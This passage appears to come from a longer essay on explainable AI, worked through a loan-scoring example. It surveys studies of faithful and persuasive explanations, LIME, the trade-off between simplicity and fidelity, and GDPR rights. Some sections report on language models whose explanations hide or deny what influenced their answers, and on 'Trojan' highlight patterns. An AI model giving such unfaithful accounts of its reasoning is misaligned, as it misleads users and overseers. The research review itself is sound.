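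The experiments used one kind of model and one subject area, and each included only one or two kinds of odd apartment. The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee regardless of how well they did. The researchers used the formula to find the model's weakness, so they knew to invent an apartment with too many bathrooms. A visible formula is evidently useful to someone with the time and a reason to search it for faults.

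A loan officer working through a pile of applications is more like the participants. Suppose a 22-year-old has the same debt and missed payment as the applicant, but a typing error changes his 1.5 years in his job to 15. His score rises from −0.7 to 2.0, and the model approves the loan. An officer who checks the sum will find it correct. A warning that the customer's age and length of service don't fit together would probably help more than another look at the formula.

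### Misreading a faithful explanation

Suppose the applicant gets the faithful letter, which attributes his low score to the combination of his debt and missed payment. He mistakes this calculation for the lender's judgement that he is careless, so he writes back to explain that he was in hospital when the payment was due. His score stays at −0.6 because the formula has no input for why a payment was missed.

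In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that this kind of misreading is normal. When people explain behaviour, they look for intentions as well as causes, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They do the same with software, so if a translation program keeps translating doctors as male, users may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men.

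Highlighted words can lead to the same habit. A reader may suppose that the model summarised the text before deciding, or that it decided first and then selected supporting evidence, but the highlighting looks the same in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg examined systems in which one network selects words and a second network receives only those words. Researchers had considered this design enough to make the highlights faithful.

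The highlights can still mislead a reader. In one of their invented examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The first network could classify the review as negative because it mentions Iran, then pass on "disappointed" because people usually highlight words like that. The second network's answer would really be based on "disappointed", but the reader would not learn that the first network had classified the review as negative because of the word "Iran".

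The pattern of highlighting can also reveal the answer. For instance, the first network could mark words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "Trojan explanation". To test whether it was possible, they trained a separate classifier to guess a system's answers from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, where chance would give 50 per cent, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. Nothing in the design prevented the second network from using the positions, though these results don't prove that it did.

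Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of steps so that the model first answers from the whole text, then selects words as evidence, and finally checks that those words lead to the same answer. Readers would then be right to take the highlighted words as evidence for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation's faithfulness "aligned" when the process matches the intentions people will read into it.

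Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, extended the argument to other kinds of explanation. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall, and people's everyday account of the accident has several parts:

- The car took the speed limit to be 50 km/h. This is its internal representation of the world.
- The sign said 20 km/h, but debris covered the camera. These facts caused the representation.
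- A hidden bump threw the car off the road. This contributed to the accident without affecting what the car represented.

People also compare what happened with what would have happened if one of these had been different. If an explanation leaves out a part, they may guess it wrongly. Jacovi and colleagues matched existing methods to these everyday concepts. For example, one method reports how much the idea of stripes mattered when a network recognised a zebra, which suggests that the network represents stripes. Every method they examined left out at least one part of the account.

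The loan letter does the same when it says "you have missed a payment". The formula uses a number, m = 1, which came from a bank's report. "Your bank reported one missed payment, and we counted it" mentions both the report and its use in the formula, and tells him where to look if the report is wrong. The lender could add that it doesn't consider why a customer missed a payment, so he wouldn't need to write the letter about the hospital.

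Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the beliefs it gives people don't conflict with the system's later behaviour. The lender can test this, and the criterion allows for people to correct their beliefs as they see more cases. But, like simulatability, it doesn't require those beliefs to be true.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even to people who know the subject. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions that need only common sense, 50 from each of two collections. They had the language model GPT-4o write arguments for and against both the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. People then rated how plausible each answer was from 1 to 5.

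When people read an argument for a wrong answer, the answer's average rating rose by 0.47 points in one collection and 0.45 in the other. Arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious after all. The gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 in the first collection and from 1.9 to 1.1 in the second. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change may reflect different raters. GPT-4o wrote the arguments on request, so the results show how persuasive generated reasons can be, but not how often a model's explanations of its own answers mislead people.

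*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations of a model's actual answers. Five groups of 25 people judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers chose people who had finished secondary school because they could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves.

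| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| R1's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

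The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by about four judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance, and increased acceptance of right answers by much more. The paper's introduction claims that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Its results show the opposite, which is visible only because the study included a control group. That share was 47.3 per cent in the control group, which received no explanation, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the others.

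The last column is more worrying. People found the one-sided arguments more helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer than R1's own reasoning text, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered. When people found R1's reasoning text helpful, they also tended to accept the answers uncritically. They accepted 86.7 per cent of them, and 43.9 per cent of those were wrong. Their judgements were right 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent when they did not find the text helpful.

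In another experiment, explanations helped people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. People corrected 27.5 per cent of the model's mistakes when they saw only its answer, and 47.5 per cent, still less than half, when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, their agreement with the model's right answers also rose from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent.

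What people could check may explain the difference between the two experiments. An LSAT question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare an explanation with the text. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants couldn't verify. Similarly, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms may convince a layperson of faulty reasoning that a doctor would notice. They recommend considering the reader's expertise when collecting ratings of how convincing an explanation is.

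The refused applicant knows his own payment history but isn't an expert on credit risk. He can therefore check the claim that he missed a payment in March, but not the claim that renters are more likely to default. A letter that begins with the facts he can check gives him a better chance of catching a mistake.

A loan officer who reviews the model's decisions may need arguments for and against each one. In the exam experiment, people who saw both kinds of argument accepted wrong answers least often, but they still accepted nearly half of them, and the groups were small. Before relying on this format, the lender should test it on old applications in which it has planted errors, and give some officers no explanation for comparison.

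## Deciding how much to simplify

Any letter short enough for the applicant to read leaves something out, so the lender has to decide what the applicant doesn't need to know. Researchers have argued about such omissions since the days of expert systems. They have also argued about whether to go further and replace the system's reasoning with something easier to follow.

### Reporting the reasoning or rebuilding it

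*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists "fidelity", meaning faithfulness, as its first requirement. Moore and Paris wanted a system to build its explanations directly from the knowledge it had used to solve the problem. They ruled out text written in advance because programmers keep changing a system and cannot ensure that the old text still describes it. They cited William Swartout for this requirement, who had built an expert system that recorded its designer's justification for each rule.

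They did not expect the system to tell the user everything. Their example is a program that advises people on improving code written in Lisp. It recommended replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Of the many differences it had on record between the two, it mentioned only that SETF works on more kinds of variable, because that was the one that mattered for making code easier to maintain. It then defined "generalized variable", because its record of the user showed that the term would be new to them. The explanation was short and suited to its reader, yet every statement in it came from the program's own knowledge.

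*Reconstructive Explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1989) treats explanation as a separate problem to solve. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which a second process works out afterwards. This process takes some of the system's steps and searches for plausible connections between them, using other information such as textbook knowledge. If the system's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer can substitute one that is easier to understand.

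Wick defends this on the grounds that human experts do the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest, and he suggests that this freedom may be part of why their explanations are good. He also thought that Swartout's justifications best suited the engineers who maintain a system, so it was not clear that the faithful approach had served ordinary users.

Wick himself counts Moore and Swartout among the researchers who treated explanation as a problem in its own right, but the two camps disagreed about what an explainer may put into the answer. In the loan case, a reconstructed letter could present the lender's reasons for penalising debt and missed payments together as part of the calculation, although the formula contains no such step. An explainer with that freedom could also write the letter that gave the applicant's rent as the reason, since renting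 plausibly connects his circumstances to a refusal.

Reconstruction is safer as a tool for the lender. Wick points out that people often notice a flaw in their own approach while explaining it to someone else, and that trying to justify a system's rules might expose exceptions in the same way. An employee trying to justify the points for long service would soon think of the 22-year-old who has had no chance to earn them.

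### Three rules for twelve applicants

Suppose the lender wants to put a rule of thumb on its website. It tests three candidate rules on twelve applicants who have all been in their jobs for two years. The formula gives the applicants these scores, and zero or above means approval.

| Debt as a share of income | No missed payments | One missed payment | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
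| 30% | 2.2 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 70% | 0.6 | −1.8 | −4.2 |

The formula approves seven of them and refuses five.

| Rule | Decisions matched | Applicants it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if debt exceeds 40% | 9 of 12 | 50% and 70% with no missed payments; 30% with two |
| Refuse if debt exceeds 40% and the customer has missed a payment | 11 of 12 | 30% with two missed payments |
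| Refuse if debt exceeds 85% with no missed payments, 40% with one or 17.5% with two | 12 of 12 | None |

Each rule is longer than the one before and matches the formula more often. The second is the best trade-off because it removes two of the three errors by adding one condition. The third removes the last error, but the reader has to remember three limits.

Fidelity counts all errors equally, although their consequences differ. The first rule would discourage two people from applying for loans they would have got, and the lender would never find out. It would also encourage someone with two missed payments to apply for a loan that the lender would refuse.

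Even the third rule leaves out employment. With five years in his job, the refused applicant would score exactly zero and get the loan, but the rule would still refuse him. The next table repeats the test on the same twelve combinations of debt and missed payments, with more years in the job.

| Rule | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Two conditions | 11 | 10 | 11 |
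| Three limits | 12 | 11 | 10 |

For someone with ten years in the job, the rule with two conditions does better than the rule with three limits. The lender worked out those limits for people with two years in the job, so they are misleadingly precise for anyone else. A longer explanation is therefore more accurate only for the kind of case its author had in mind.

### How LIME strikes the balance

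LIME makes this kind of compromise automatically for a single case. It treats the model as a sealed box and works in five steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by changing the applicant's debt or greying out parts of a photograph.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.
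5. It shows the user which inputs have the largest weights.

The fourth step is where LIME minimises the sum L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The error L is usually a weighted sum of squares:

L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, f(z) is the model's output, and g(z) is the simple formula's output. The complexity Ω can be the number of inputs the simple formula uses.

The three website rules show the trade-off between the two parts. Suppose the lender gives each rule one point for every applicant it gets wrong, plus a penalty of λ for every condition or limit the reader has to remember, and wants the rule with the lowest total. The last column of the table counts only the refused applicant and the four people one step away from him in debt or missed payments.

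| Rule | Total for all twelve | Total for the five nearest |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 3 + λ | 1 + λ |
| Two conditions | 1 + 2λ | 2λ |
| Three limits | 3λ | 3λ |

Across all twelve applicants, the explanation with three limits is best if λ is below 1, the one with two conditions is best if λ is between 1 and 2, and the one with a single condition is best if λ is above 2. λ represents how much harder one more condition makes the explanation for a reader. The mathematics doesn't determine its value, so the lender would have to estimate it by testing readers.

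For applicants close to the refused one, the three limits are never the better choice, because the rule with two conditions is already right about all of them. It is easier to be brief and accurate about one person's situation than about all customers, which is the main attraction of LIME, but a reader may apply a local explanation too widely.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects the numbers. If the lender fits a weighted sum to the five nearest applicants, the result is the earlier approximation (4.4 − 6d − 2m for two years in the job). If it gives all twelve applicants equal weight, the result is 4.2 − 6d − 1.8m. Both give the refused applicant a score of −0.6. The first correctly deducts 2 points for his missed payment, while the second deducts only 1.8. But the first would wrongly refuse someone with debts of 10 per cent and two missed payments, whereas the second gets all twelve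 decisions right, although two of its scores are exactly on the pass mark.

### Can a false model explain anything?

Critics of LIME and similar methods object that these methods only rationalise a model's outputs. The simple formula such a method fits works differently from the model and sometimes gives different outputs. Critics say it makes people think they understand the model when they don't.

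False models are common in science and can still improve understanding, which is a good reply from the philosophy of science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted each other, though no real gas behaves this way. A more accurate equation corrects for both assumptions, but the simple law is close enough in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. Biologists who model how vampire bats come to share food may assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This is plainly false of bats, but it lets the biologists focus on the long-term benefit of returning favours.

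Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. They make a model simple enough to grasp, and they can also show which factors don't matter. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules don't attract each other, so physicists learn that they can ignore the attraction under the conditions where the law holds. LIME does something similar when it greys out most of a photograph. If LIME's simplifications are useful idealisations, the difference between its formula and the model is not enough reason to reject it.

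The reply shows that a simplified model can explain, but not that any particular one does. Physicists know when the gas law breaks down, such as at high pressures, but a loan customer doesn't know when a rule of thumb fails. An explanation that leaves out his years in the job implies that they don't matter. That is a fair idealisation if he is thinking about next year, when the lender would still refuse him, but it is wrong if he is willing to wait three years. In practice, LIME and SHAP can also pick out different inputs as the most important for the same decision, and at least one of them must then mislead a user who takes its account as a complete explanation.

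In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) object to winning people's trust with a simple account of a complicated system when those people can't tell where the account falls short. They call this "fundamentally unethical", and they consider it worse to design the explanation to hide undesirable features. By this standard, it would be unethical for a lender to publish only the debt limits because customers might object to the points for long service. Their objection does not rule out simplifying for other reasons, or with the limits made clear.

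They also discuss Bernease Herman's distinction between descriptive explanations, which aim to show how a system works, and persuasive ones, which researchers have shaped to suit the people judging them. Herman warns that human ratings are strongly biased towards simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on these ratings may produce persuasive systems while believing they are producing transparent ones. The Frogger ratings only partly support this, because the raters mostly preferred the longer reasons.

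Gilpin and colleagues propose offering a range of descriptions, from the simplest to the most complete, and judging a method by its performance across the whole range instead of at one point. For the website rules, that means publishing all three results (9, 11 and 12 out of 12) and letting people decide whether another condition is worth remembering. They treat completeness as how many situations an explanation lets someone anticipate, so these results measure fidelity, not faithfulness.

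### Is the trade-off a law?

Some researchers have tried to prove that simpler explanations must be less accurate. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. According to its theorem, no explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model can match the model perfectly. An explanation that always gives the model's output is itself a program for computing that output, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

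The theorem still allows some explanations to be both short and exact, because the shortest program for a model can be far shorter than the model itself. A network with a million weights might have learned only addition, and a few lines explaining how to add and carry digits would then match its outputs perfectly. The theorem also concerns only fidelity, not faithfulness.

"Perfectly" is also a strict requirement. If none of the lender's customers had ever missed a payment, the lender could drop both terms that contain m and never be wrong about any of them. The paper tries to extend its result to errors averaged over the cases that occur. It argues that adding corrections for the cases that never occur could restore the full model, and that the combination would be shorter than the shortest program. But the corrections also take up space, and the paper gives no reason to think the total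 would be shorter.

A lender would also want to know how much accuracy each simplification loses. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) uses a score called perplexity to measure how well probabilistic models predict. It shows that a model with a short enough complete explanation cannot reach the best possible score, but notes that this argument reveals no clear relation between the explanation's length and the score. The model might fall just short of the best score or far short of it.

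The largest gap is between a short program and one that people can understand. A fourth rule for the website could multiply the debt percentage by the number of missed payments and refuse anyone whose result is above 40. This shorter rule has a single condition, yet it matches the formula on all twelve applicants because it includes the joint effect that the other rules have to work around. It would fail on some other applicants, such as someone with debts of 90 per cent and no missed payments, whom the rule would accept and the formula would refuse. Some readers would find the multiplication easy and others would find it baffling, a difference that no measure of program length can capture.

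#### Leaving out truths and adding falsehoods

An explanation can be simplified by reducing its soundness, which is how truthful its contents are, or its completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. Todd Kulesza and colleagues drew this distinction, and in a small 2013 experiment with a music recommender they found that completeness mattered more for helping people understand the system. But people found very unsound explanations more demanding and trusted them less, even though simplifying is meant to make explanations easier to follow.

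The lender can easily correct its false explanation, "We refuse anyone who owes more than 40 per cent", by adding the conditions under which that limit applies: "With one missed payment and two years in your job, the limit is 40 per cent." The new explanation is true but covers far fewer people, so it is incomplete rather than unsound. Readers can also tell from the conditions that other people may have different limits.

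#### Changing only the language

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations become more convincing at the expense of faithfulness. They gave two small language models questions in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, check a claim against a text, or recognise hate speech. They then had to copy the words that served as evidence and explain the answer, either in the language of the question or in English. Companies often want English explanations for staff who can't read the customer's language.

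The researchers measured how well the copied words agreed with the words people had marked as evidence. They also masked the copied words and recorded how often the model's answer changed, which is their version of comprehensiveness. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B compared Hindi sentences, switching the explanation to English raised the agreement score from 0.42 to 0.47, but masking the copied words changed the answer in only 46 per cent of cases, down from 72 per cent. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so it had not simply misunderstood the questions.

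Masking the evidence had less effect with English explanations in all 24 combinations of model, task and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Agreement with people's choices rose in 16 combinations and fell in the other 8. The results for individual questions, given only for Qwen, were also mixed.

| Effect of switching to English | Comparing sentences | Recognising hate speech |
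|---|---|---|
| Agreement rose, effect of masking fell | 41% | 18% |
| Agreement fell, effect of masking rose | 12% | 9% |
| Both fell | 22% | 51% |
| Both rose | 7% | 4% |
| Mixed or no change | 18% | 18% |

The hate-speech results are the most worrying for anyone who audits a system in translation. In one example, the Chinese explanation cited a slur that had affected the answer, but the English one left it out and cited general hostility instead.

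The experiment shows that faithfulness can fall when comprehensibility rises, or the reverse, but not that this must happen. The cases where both fell don't refute a trade-off, because a poor explanation can be worse in both respects. The rare cases where both rose are more informative, because they show that the original explanation could be improved in both respects.

English also did better on one of the usual tests. Keeping only the copied words preserved the model's answer more often in all 24 combinations, which researchers would normally take as a good sign. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this result, together with the weaker effect of masking, suggests the copied words were neat summaries that the model didn't need. That is a reasonable reading, but someone who only tested keeping the copied words would have reached the opposite conclusion about faithfulness. The study measured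 how convincing the explanations were, mainly through word agreement, and not whether anyone understood them, so its trade-off is between faithfulness and plausibility.

#### Training a model to disclose its reasons

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that training a model to be more faithful made its explanations shorter, which suggests that faithful explanations don't have to be longer. In the kind of question they used, the model has to say why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and it might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to wanting the credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

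They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each:

1. They asked the model each question with and without the inserted word and recorded whether its answer changed.
2. They showed it the altered question and its own answer, and had it write 16 explanations.
3. An explanation earned 1 if it mentioned a word that had changed the answer, or left out a word that had not. Otherwise it earned 0.
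4. They adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring explanations more likely.

They used equal numbers of influential and uninfluential words, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning the word. They scored the results with a correlation between influence and mention, as Siegel and colleagues had done. The correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The paper reports higher figures for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but it gives the same figures for a separate task in which the models only had to detect an influence, so it is unclear which task they belong to.

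In that separate task, after ordinary training on examples, the models could often identify whether a word had changed their answer. But their explanations still tended to include denials that it had.

After the reward training, the explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the inserted word. They did not copy more of the question, so the models had not learned to earn the reward that way. The shorter explanations were also more faithful on this narrow measure, which is evidence against a strict trade-off. Cheah and colleagues did not test whether people found the explanations easier to understand, and they warn that the shorter ones may leave out context that a human overseer needs.

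Before training, the researchers recorded which words influenced the models' answers, and they never updated the record. The answers may have changed during training to fit that record, so the improvement in scores may not come entirely from better disclosure. The researchers also did not measure whether the models became worse at answering the questions.

The trade-off is still real. Gilpin and colleagues describe a method called DeepRED, which turns a neural network into a decision tree that matches it closely, but the tree can be too large to use. Once an explanation contains nothing irrelevant and its wording suits the reader, any further cut removes something true. Many explanations are far from that point and could still become both clearer and more accurate.

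### What the lender should leave out

European law requires the lender to achieve both aims. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the lender must provide information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", in clear and plain language. In its 2025 judgment on credit scoring, the CJEU held that a person can also demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" (paragraph 66, quoted by the German site datenschutz-notizen). The word "actually" seems to rule out replacing the real reasoning with a reconstruction, however sensible.

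An explanation must include at least what its purpose requires. According to the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. An omission is therefore unacceptable if it hides a possible ground for a challenge, such as a payment that the bank wrongly reported as missed.

Checking an explanation takes more information than understanding it. The expert in the Austrian case wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could verify what it told her. A lender may object that such details are trade secrets. Under the GDPR's preamble, trade secrecy can justify protecting some information, but not refusing all of it. If secrecy prevents disclosure, the dispute can go to private proceedings, according to Data Protection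 Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the American standards agency NIST, offers a more general checklist. The system should give an explanation, its intended readers should understand it, it should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design. The principles are guidance and do not set passing scores. They allow the amount of detail to vary. For example, a neuroscientist describes a new finding differently to a colleague, a student and a friend, and a tornado warning works because it is short and leaves out any explanation of the weather.

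#### Put the omissions in the letter

For the refused applicant, the lender could write:

"We refused your application because your debts equal half your income and your bank reported one missed payment. Our formula takes off extra points when a customer has both. With two years in your job and one missed payment, your debts would have to be 40 per cent of your income or less. The limit rises the longer you stay in your job. We do not consider why a payment was missed."

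The letter leaves out every weight in the formula, but each sentence is true. It mentions employment because he can act on it.

One way to test an omission is to put the missing fact back and ask whether it would change what the reader does. If the applicant only wants to know whether the lender has his details right, his years in the job matter little, because they added points. If he wants a loan in future, they could change what he does next. The lender can't know which he wants, so it should include the fact when that takes only one sentence.

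#### Offer more detail in layers

Some readers will want more than the letter, so the lender could link to a table of debt limits, calculated from the formula as (3 − m + 0.2y) / (4 + 2m).

| Years in the job | No missed payments | One missed payment | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 40% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 125% | 67% | 37.5% |

A reader who has forgotten algebra can find his own row and column in the table. Except for values that fall between rows, the table shows who gets a loan as accurately as the formula does, and it is more useful to him. A third layer could give the formula with his own numbers worked through.

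Even when later layers give more detail, the letter has to be safe to act on by itself, because many people will read only that. If it gave 40 per cent as the limit for everyone and the table corrected this two clicks later, Gilpin and colleagues' objection would still apply to readers who stopped at the letter.

#### Write different versions from one calculation

Besides the letter, the lender still has to supply the engineer's sum and the auditor's formula. A loan officer may also need a warning, which neither of them would ask for, when an application is unlike those the lender designed the formula to assess. Consider a customer with debts of 150 per cent of income, one missed payment and 45 years in the same job. The formula gives her 2.0 points, enough for approval, because it adds points for length of service without limit. The officer could read a perfectly accurate explanation of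 that score and still not know that the formula was never meant for such a case. Phillips and colleagues would have the system report that it can't give a reliable answer.

The versions may differ in length and vocabulary, but they should not contradict each other. If the applicant's letter blames his debt and missed payment while the officer's screen highlights his short time in the job, one of them is wrong or uses an unstated baseline. The lender can prevent this by producing every version from the same saved calculation. The auditor can check for contradictions by choosing a few customers and working out from each version what would have changed the decision.
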